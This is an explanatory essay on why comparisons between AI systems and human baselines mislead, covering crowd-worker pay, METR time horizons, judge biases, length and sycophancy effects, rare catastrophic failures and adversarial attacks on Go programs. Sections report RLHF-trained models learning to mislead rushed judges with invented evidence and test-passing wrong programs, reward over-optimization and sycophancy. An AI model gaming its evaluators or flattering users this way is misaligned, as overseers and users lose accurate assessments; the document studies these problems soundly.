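Short, low-paid tasks can produce a low human baseline even when the participants have passed a screening test. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) studied questions that imply more than their literal meaning. They gave writers an everyday question and an intention, and asked them to briefly describe a situation in which the question would convey that intention. One example was "Are we having dinner at home tonight?", intended as an insult. A human writer described a husband asking his wife this after a failed home-cooked meal. GPT‑4o described an adult child mockingly asking a parent after seeing a messy dining area.

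The 16 writers came from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. They took an average of two minutes and four seconds per item. At the study's minimum rate of $12 an hour, that time is worth about 41 cents.

Other participants then judged GPT‑4o's scenes more novel in 37% of cases and the human writers' in 22%, with no clear preference in 40%. Counting each tie as half a win gives GPT‑4o a win rate of about 57%. The human scenes scored higher on accuracy, meaning readers were more likely to understand the intended comment.

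Arai and Ren conclude that people tend to write safer, more predictable scenes. That may be true of people who spend two minutes on each scene. The first idea that comes to mind is often conventional, and someone earning about 41 cents per scene has little reason to look for another. By comparison, the WebGPT demonstrators spent about 15 minutes on each answer. A fairer test of originality would give the same writers ten minutes per scene and a bonus for surprising the judges.

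Selection also favored GPT‑4o. It could decline a combination of question and intention that seemed implausible, and the researchers discarded its scenes when the implied meaning was too close to the literal one. They then drew the writers' assignments from the part of the dataset that had passed a human check, so the writers worked on combinations that GPT‑4o had already handled well.

### Pay and who agrees to take part

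Pay can affect a baseline by changing who signs up. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found in one study that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) write that they believe the cut affected who took part.

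A larger problem was that more developers refused to join because they didn't want to do some of their work without AI. If the developers who benefit most from AI stay out, those who remain will show a smaller speedup, so Becker and colleagues think their new estimate is probably too low.

Tests of AI against unaided people have the same problem. A researcher can still offer programmers $50 an hour to work without AI, but those who accept may not be typical of the profession. They could be less skilled because better programmers can earn more elsewhere, or more skilled at unaided work because they still practice it. Without more information about them, it's hard to say whether the baseline is too low or too high.

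### How METR times people

METR also uses human baselines to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, so every mistake in timing people becomes a mistake in the AI's score.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, METR reports timing people on most of the longer tasks. The participants had professional experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, about five years on average according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other participants.

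These are better conditions than most studies provide, and the bonuses reward effort. But a bonus for speed may also shorten the recorded times, which would make the tasks look easier and the AI's time horizon shorter. The bonuses were part of the standard terms, so we can't tell from the results how much difference they made.

METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. It excluded the rest because the person failed, the task wasn't part of the study or there was another problem, such as someone using forbidden AI tools. Leaving out failures can make a task look easier than it is. Suppose three programmers try to fix a bug. One succeeds in two hours, and the other two give up after six. The average successful time is two hours, so an AI that fixes the bug gets credit for a two-hour task, even though most programmers would need much longer.

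In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the AI time horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's human task times were consistently wrong by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model with a ten-hour horizon might really have one of about four hours or 23 hours.

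The growth rate was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that makes every task look half as long affects old and new models alike. An error that grows with task difficulty would change the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short, and the reanalysis couldn't test for that.

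METR's November 2026 update to its results added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to an account relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that model abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

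Models remained weaker at tasks that depend on judgment than at coding. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A human baseline for coding is therefore a poor guide to how a model compares with the same people at other parts of their jobs.

### When the human baseline includes AI

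METR's early time horizon estimates also drew on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks such as making a training program run faster. Participants had eight hours to get the best score they could, and their average became the standard an AI had to reach. Unlike in METR's other tasks, participants could use AI tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that this may have raised the human scores, which would make the standard harder for an AI working alone to reach.

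AI help can have the same effect when the measure is time. If a programmer with an assistant finishes a four-hour task in two hours, the task counts as a two-hour task, and an AI that completes it gets credit for two hours instead of four. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis using a different set of tasks, avoids this by defining the baseline as a typical AI researcher working without AI. But it used language models to estimate how long such a person would take instead of timing anyone, and errors in those estimates affect the baseline.

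A baseline with AI help is useful if readers know about the help. Secret use is worse because readers think they are seeing unaided human work. Suppose an AI's answers win 60% of comparisons with answers that people really wrote, but 40% of the "human" answers in a test come from participants who copied them from the same AI. If those comparisons split evenly, the measured win rate is:

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%

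Copying therefore hides part of the AI's lead. If the AI won only 40% of comparisons with people's own answers, the same amount of copying would raise its win rate to 44% and hide part of the human lead. In both cases the result moves toward 50%, so a study with enough copying could report that the AI matches people when it doesn't. METR could catch some offenders by recording their screens, but a researcher who hires strangers online and receives only finished text has much less evidence to check.

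### The average person, the best person and the committee

Researchers also have to decide how to combine several people's results. Suppose five people take a 100-question test. Each has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. An AI scores 80%.

| Human baseline | Calculation | Human score | AI's 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | Given | 70% | Wins |
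| Best of the five | Typical top score | About 75% | Wins |
| Committee of all five | Chance that at least three are right | 84% | Loses |
| One person with two attempts and a perfect checker | 1 − 0.3² | 91% | Loses |

The same AI scores ten points above the average person and four points below the committee, so a headline writer could cite this test to claim either that it outperforms humans or that it falls short of them.

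The best person's score is misleading in this example because all five are equally good. The top scorer was lucky and would probably get about 70% on a new set of questions. In a real group, some people are better than others, so the best score reflects both skill and luck. A researcher can separate the two by picking the top scorer on one set of questions and testing that person on another.

The last row matters when the AI had several attempts. An AI that gets 33% of questions right on a single attempt can reach 80% with four independent attempts and a checker that always recognizes a correct answer, because 1 − 0.67⁴ is about 0.80. It then appears to be ten points ahead of a person who had one attempt, even though it is less than half as accurate when both have one attempt. The 91% in the table is probably too high, since people tend to repeat their own mistakes, but even a modest improvement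 from checking their work could put the person ahead.

On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the average crowd worker solved 77% and a human panel solved 98%, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. A model that solved 90% would beat the average crowd worker but not the panel. The panel's figure counts a puzzle if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. This is a good way to check that people can solve the puzzles, but it doesn't mean that any one person, or a committee voting on answers, scored 98%.

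The group also tried to combine many technical and scientific tests into one scale of ability:

| Person, group or model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 |
| GPT‑5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

GPT‑5, the strongest model in its data, ranks above the expert and below the committee. Newer models may well have passed the committee too, but there is little evidence for where the committee belongs, because its position depends on two results. One is from a hard mathematics test, where teams of about 40 exceptional students and experts solved 35% of the problems between them in four and a half hours. The other, 79.6% on a finance test, is how often experts agreed with one another, not a committee's score. The top performer's position also depends on two scores.

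When the group added tests of common sense, the scale wrongly placed the average person above the experts, because the average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. Comparing groups of people is unreliable when they haven't taken the same tests.

### People working with AI

Except for those with AI help, these baselines all compare a person or group with a machine. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that this comparison steers developers toward replacing people, and that researchers should instead measure how well people and AI work together.

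Testing people with the model's help is also useful in practice. An employer choosing between a programmer and a model can also give the programmer the model, but can't predict from their separate scores how well that will work. For example, testing CriticGPT only against contractors would not have shown the benefit of having contractors edit its reviews.

The main objection is that such tests are slow and expensive. Researchers have to recruit people and wait for them to finish, by which time a better model may be available. People also differ in how well they use AI, so a team's low score may reflect an inexperienced user. And some systems have to work without a person's help. A passenger in a driverless car needs to know how well the car drives by itself, and a team's score could hide a serious weakness that the person on the team happened to catch.

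Testing a person and a model as a team also doesn't show whether the model surpassed the people whose work it learned from. If a writer and a model together produce a better summary than the writer alone, the model may have contributed only speed, or the writer may have corrected its worst mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to test the person alone, the model alone and the two together on the same tasks.

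People who will work without AI are becoming harder to recruit, as METR found with its developers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence about the difference between the two models on that task, but the study didn't measure how long participants would have needed without either model.

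## What were the judges rewarding when they preferred the AI?

A win rate also depends on what the judges liked. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants read notes by one person and by an AI on phrases that demean disabled people. They rated the two about equally on the separate parts of the task. The person usually scored slightly higher for identifying the phrases, the AI usually scored higher for correcting them, and preferences for the explanations were evenly split. But when participants chose an annotator overall, 43.9% picked the AI, 23.4% picked the person and the rest had no preference. Counting each tie as half a win gives the AI a win rate of 60%. The paper attributes this preference to the AI's style and structure, which readers may reasonably value but which don't show that the AI is better at spotting ableist language.

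### A test the model has practiced for

The judges' tastes matter more when developers trained the model on the choices of similar judges. In the Reddit summary study, contractors from the same group made the comparisons that trained the reward model and judged the final summaries. The posters who wrote the human summaries had never seen a comparison or received any feedback.

A simple model shows what this can do to a win rate. Suppose a judge's opinion of an answer has two parts:

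judge's score = quality + appeal

Appeal is whatever the judge likes that doesn't make the answer better, such as a confident tone. Suppose also that quality and appeal vary independently across the model's answers, each following a bell curve. If the developer selects answers with high scores, both parts rise, and the expected share of the gain that is real improvement is:

share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of appeal)

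If quality and appeal vary equally, half of the gain is quality. If appeal has half the spread of quality, its variance is a quarter as large, and 80% of the gain is quality. In either case, a test with similar judges counts the whole gain in the model's favor. Training on preferences therefore improves the work, as long as judges can perceive quality at all, but the test exaggerates the improvement. In a fairer contest, the demonstrators would also see thousands of the judges' verdicts and could adjust their work.

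Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI project in which the labelers rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. Those labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original. Because of that experience, Stiennon and colleagues trained their own contractors closely to share the researchers' standard.

High agreement among judges doesn't rule out a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that strain from shared working conditions could bias many raters in the same direction, and checking whether they agree would not reveal it. Nor would it reveal any taste that the judges have in common.

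### When the reward rises and the quality falls

A reward model is an imperfect copy of its judges, so a developer can train too hard against it. To limit this, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty during training:

training reward = reward model's score − β × drift from the cloned model

Drift measures how much more probable the new model makes a summary than the cloned model did. A small β lets the model drift further to increase its reward. The researchers trained a series of models, each with a different penalty, to maximize the score from an early version of the reward model. They then asked contractors to compare these models' summaries with the posters' own.

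A little optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more, the reward model kept predicting improvement while the contractors liked the summaries less, and eventually its predictions were the opposite of what people preferred. This is called over-optimization. One poster wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Many of its other summaries had the same misspellings and ended with pleas for help, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

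No judge would prefer that summary, so when human judges prefer a model's output to people's, that is good evidence that the model hasn't reached this stage. Judges can catch flaws that belong only to the reward model, but they are much less likely to catch flaws it learned from people, because they share them.

### How much of the gain is length?

Length is the best-documented example. Stiennon and colleagues had contractors improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people preferred it. When the edit also made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model was accurate in other respects. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the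 time.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's gain came from length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons, including the public WebGPT data, where RLHF increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared WebGPT answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions. The 2% is rough because few of the earlier answers were as long as the later ones. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and 15% of the gain remained.

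Next they discarded the reward model and rewarded only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

An answer of exactly the target length gets a reward of 1, whatever its content. The table shows how often each method beat the pre-RLHF model.

| Training data | RLHF with a learned reward | RLHF with the length reward | Longest of eight answers, no RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
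| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length reward did about as well as a reward learned from thousands of preferences. But length is not the whole explanation. In the last column, picking the longest of eight answers helped little on two of the three datasets, even though those answers were longer than the ones length training produced. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on drift kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

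The judges in this experiment were language models imitating people, and may themselves favor longer answers. The researchers also didn't test OpenAI's WebGPT, so we can't conclude that its lead over its demonstrators came from length. But the experiment shows how a slight preference for longer answers can become stronger. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the original WebGPT comparisons, yet the new reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

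Controlling for length can remove this advantage, as it removed part of the lead in the Reddit research. But it can also overcorrect, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

### Errors in a confident voice

Statistical adjustment is harder for tone, because a confident answer may be confident for good reason. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied tone directly. They instructed several language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, hid the instruction from crowd workers, and asked the workers to mark errors. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. Leaving out cases where the model declined to answer, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of answers:

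| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, while the crowd found the fewest in them. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their marks aren't a neutral standard, but the gap is very large. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

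The workers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically made more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. At that speed, a judge has to rely heavily on how an answer sounds.

This affects comparisons with people. In a related experiment, crowd workers found factual errors in 8.3% of human-written references and in 4.2% to 6.9% of the answers from four models. It is unknown whether the models were actually more accurate, because the workers apparently missed most of the models' errors and the researchers didn't check the human references themselves.

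Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors influenced overall ratings less than refusals did. More assertive answers got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may simply seem more assertive. They also found preliminary signs that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but the models they compared differed in other ways too.

### Agreeing with the reader

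Judges also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's habit of endorsing what the user already believes. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) says that Sharma and colleagues studied comparisons Anthropic had collected to train its helpful and harmless assistant, and found that people more often preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also says that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

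Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes the habit worse. An extreme case shows the mechanism. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake in 10% of its answers, and the reward model scores each of these above every answer that corrects the mistake. The best of 16 answers will endorse the mistake unless all 16 correct it:

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

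Selecting the best of 16 responses magnifies whichever tendency the reward model has, so if the reward model instead scores corrections higher, the selected response will almost never endorse the mistake.

To see which tendency real reward models have, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing from more candidates made a model agree with the mistake more often, but on the rest it made the model more truthful.

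A demonstrator who politely corrects a false assumption could therefore lose to a model that accepts it. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, because a judge who shares the misconception will think the correction is wrong. If they're right, the bias matters more for public rankings in which users judge replies to their own questions than for WebGPT, whose judges mostly assessed answers to questions from Reddit.

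### Wrong answers that judges approved

Given these biases, training on approval might teach a model to make wrong answers convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 150 hours of human judging. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently.

In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. The judges were 35 people hired on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten college students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Judges earned more for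 correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced the work.

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one that imitated people's evaluations of this task and one that had learned from general chat preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had observed that judges usually wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

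| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the work barely improved, and with the general reward the reading model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't be due to a different mix of problems. With the task reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

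Wen and colleagues report that between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF. Lower effort doesn't explain this, since judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so judges relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. One incorrect program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and was easier to recognize as wrong.

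The three-minute limit matters because a 5,000-token passage is about 3,750 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Judges therefore had to depend on the model's argument. Crowd workers often judge under similar pressure, but GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on each comparison. The experiment used small models and didn't vary the judges' skill or time. It also compared two versions of a model, so it can't show whether wrong answers written by people would have been less convincing.

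A more basic dispute concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three setups, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on the forum post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reported that Wen had defended the setup as realistic, but the commenter was unconvinced.

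If the critics are right, the judges still approved those wrong answers, but the cause may have been faulty training rather than ordinary RLHF. One failed rerun doesn't show that the effect is absent elsewhere, and the critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rushed judges' approval can rise without the work improving, but weak evidence of how often normal training causes this.

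### AI judges and AI writing

AI judges are less limited by time than people, since a model can read 5,000 tokens in seconds, but they introduce another bias. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked language models to choose between products, papers or films from descriptions written by people or by AI. The models tended to choose the items with AI-written descriptions.

Those descriptions might have been better, so it helps to compare AI and human verdicts on the same texts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for short stories. Human judges found significant differences on only two of 11 measures of creativity, both in favor of the AI stories. An AI judge strongly favored the AI stories, although it was not told who had written them. Similarly, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models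 preferred résumés they had written to equivalent human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

AI judges seem mostly to prefer AI writing in general, rather than their own model's writing in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed the data from Laurito and colleagues and detected no extra preference for a judge's own model. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two AI judges gave their own model family win rates about three or four points higher than other AI judges did, and another gave its family a win rate about three points lower. Researchers often combine judges from several companies to cancel such differences. This works well for comparing AI models with one another, but it doesn't cancel a preference for AI writing that all the judges share, which is the bias that matters when comparing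 AI with a person.

The judges may have preferred the AI partly because its writing was familiar to them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges in medicine, cites research showing that AI judges favor text they find predictable. It also cites work suggesting that they may prefer AI answers to clinicians' partly because of length and style.

Author names can bias AI judges against the AI. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that AI judges gave texts lower scores under an AI's name than under a person's. Hiding the names is still necessary, but a judge that can't see them may favor the AI.

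Despite these biases, AI judges preferred the human summaries in the 2026 test that gave crowd workers two hours per summary. When AI judges favor AI work by a wide margin, as on GDPval-AA, researchers could have professionals judge a sample of the same pairs to see how much of the margin remains.

### When pleasing readers is the aim

Preferences are the right measure for some work. If a customer wants a birthday poem, no hidden quality matters more than whether the customer likes it. Clarity is also a merit in writing meant to inform. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with AI-revised versions. They tended to prefer the revised versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but disagreed about which were more trustworthy.

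People evidently choose AI writing even when they suspect a machine wrote it. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 people compare AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. Asking both questions together may have influenced the replies, and people might not use the answer they say they would "like".

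Explicit criteria can change the result, though not always in favor of people. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers who checked for specific errors before giving an overall rating gave ratings that followed those errors more closely. The human references ranked last of five with these workers, by a tiny margin, and third with workers who gave only an overall rating. Better criteria are of limited use if judges can't find the errors, so Hosking and colleagues recommend trained judges with an incentive to be careful.

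Expert judges can prefer human work even when general readers prefer the AI's, as the MFA-trained readers did with fiction from prompted models. Professional translators usually ranked human translations at or near the top. But experts preferred the AI's writing when developers had fine-tuned the model on an author's books. For that writing, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found no significant difference between the preferences of experts and general readers. CriticGPT's lead over paid code reviewers is hard to attribute to taste alone, because the judges could check each review against a known bug.

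## Does winning more comparisons make an AI more reliable than people?

Even judges who noticed every flaw couldn't measure reliability with a win rate, because a disastrous answer counts as only one loss.

### Better in 70% of cases, ruinous in one of 500

Suppose a company is choosing between an AI and a pharmacist to answer customers' questions about their medicines. The AI's answer is better in 70% of cases. But one in 500 of the AI's answers could put a customer in the hospital, which is 20 times the pharmacist's rate of one in 10,000.

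If the company tests the AI on 500 questions, the chance of seeing no ruinous answer is:

(1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

More than a third of such tests would therefore contain no sign of the problem. A single ruinous answer would lower the win rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, far less than the margin of error.

The AI could still be the better choice if a ruinous answer isn't too harmful. Suppose its answer is one point better in 70% of cases and one point worse in the other 30%, for an average lead of 0.4 points. Its extra risk of ruin is 0.0019 per answer (1/500 minus 1/10,000), which cancels the lead if a ruinous answer loses about 210 points (0.4 / 0.0019). An answer about medicines could plausibly be 210 times as harmful as an ordinary difference in quality, but a product description probably couldn't.

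Few preference studies collect the numbers needed for this calculation. On GDPval, OpenAI checked the GPT‑5 work that lost comparisons for catastrophic mistakes, but did not check the professionals' work for them.

### What a test without failures can show

If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

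(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 500 | 1 in 167 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The company would need 30,000 cases without an error to show that the AI fails no more often than the pharmacist. Some industries have far stricter standards. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such an error, so engineers also have to analyze how each part could fail.

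The rule works only if the test cases resemble a random draw from real use. Suppose 2% of customers' questions are about combinations of drugs, and the AI gets 10% of those ruinously wrong but no others, for an overall rate of one in 500. If the testers ask only about single drugs, even 30,000 answers with no ruinous errors are no evidence about combinations. WebGPT had a milder version of this problem. It beat its demonstrators on ordinary questions but did worse than people on questions chosen to be misleading.

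The cases also have to be independent, and 30,000 rewordings of 300 questions are closer to 300 independent cases than to 30,000. Someone also has to recognize the failures, and rushed judges often miss them.

Hostile users are a bigger problem for the rule because they search for a case that fails and then repeat it, instead of picking cases at random. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary cases can occur every time for someone who knows how to cause it.

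### Go programs that lose to a weak opponent

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, called an adversary, just to beat it.

Go programs usually improve by playing against themselves, but this adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

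Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at this setting. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

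The adversary loses at Go to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99%. That estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

People can use the trick without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against KataGo and four other strong programs.

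KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This nearly stopped the original adversary from winning, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses, including the developers' own, against newly trained adversaries.

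| Defense | Results of new attacks |
|---|---|
| Practice with ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Lost 65% of games to a ring attack at 4,096 visits, and 91% to a different trick at 512 visits |
| The same, with more practice, KataGo of May 2024 | Lost 56% to a ring attack at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training against an adversary that also kept improving | Lost 81% at 512 visits to an adversary trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power |
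| A different type of neural network | Still lost to ring attacks |

More search helps KataGo defend against the ring attack. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, the attack won only 27% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But the defenses worked mostly against attacks the programs had practiced against, and small changes to the ring got past them. People handle all these variations about equally easily.

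The last defense used a different type of network from the one in KataGo and similar programs, to test whether the network type caused the flaw. The resulting program had the same flaw, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never have to learn to judge shapes that neither side builds.

KataGo is still an excellent practice partner for a student, because it does beat ordinary opponents. But those wins were almost useless for predicting how it would do against someone looking for a weakness. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be one of the easier games in which to build a robust system, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the programs are so much stronger than people.

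The comparison with people is a little uneven, because an attacker can practice against a frozen program until a trick works, and nobody can do that with a Go professional. Such a search might find weaknesses in a professional too. But unlike a frozen program, which will lose the same way again, a professional who lost to the ring once would watch for it in the next game.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

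The ring trick also works on Go programs by different teams. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists six, including Leela Zero, Golaxy and FineArt. Wang and colleagues' adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players, who could adapt the idea to each program, did much better.

Two equally accurate services can carry very different risks if one makes the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies receive the same unusual question on the same day. If each has its own pharmacist, with an independent 1% chance of giving a ruinous answer, about 10 pharmacies will get it wrong, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose they all get the same answer from one model, and 1% of its answers to unusual questions are ruinous. Over many such questions, the average is still 10 wrong pharmacies per question,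 but the errors all come from the one question in 100 on which the model gives all 1,000 pharmacies a ruinous answer.

Shared flaws also make a second opinion less useful. If two reviewers each miss an error with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

chance that both miss it = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, the chance that both miss a given error is 1% if their misses are unrelated and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. If they always miss the same errors, the chance is 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. People's errors aren't independent either, as the experts who overrated long ears of corn showed. Copies of a model may also differ somewhat, because outputs vary from run to run. But copies have had exactly the same training, while different people have had different teachers and experiences.

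The US road safety regulator opened a recall query in November into 2,895 cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, according to The Machine Record, an online registry of AI incidents. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix by November 17, 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date.

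Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, and a growing fleet would have more incidents even at a constant rate. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but nobody can correct thousands of them at once. Waymo's cars share software, so a flaw can affect every car and a successful fix can reach them all just as quickly.

### Agents that succeed once and then fail

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Its average success rate can hide how predictable it is. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Another always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at a tenth. Both average 90%, but repeating each task five times separates them:

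| | Succeeds at least once in five | Succeeds all five times |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 99.999% | 59% |
| Second agent | 90% of tasks | 90% of tasks |

The second agent is easier to use safely, because its owner can give the tenth kind of task to a person. The first agent is better if someone can check five attempts at a task and keep a good one.

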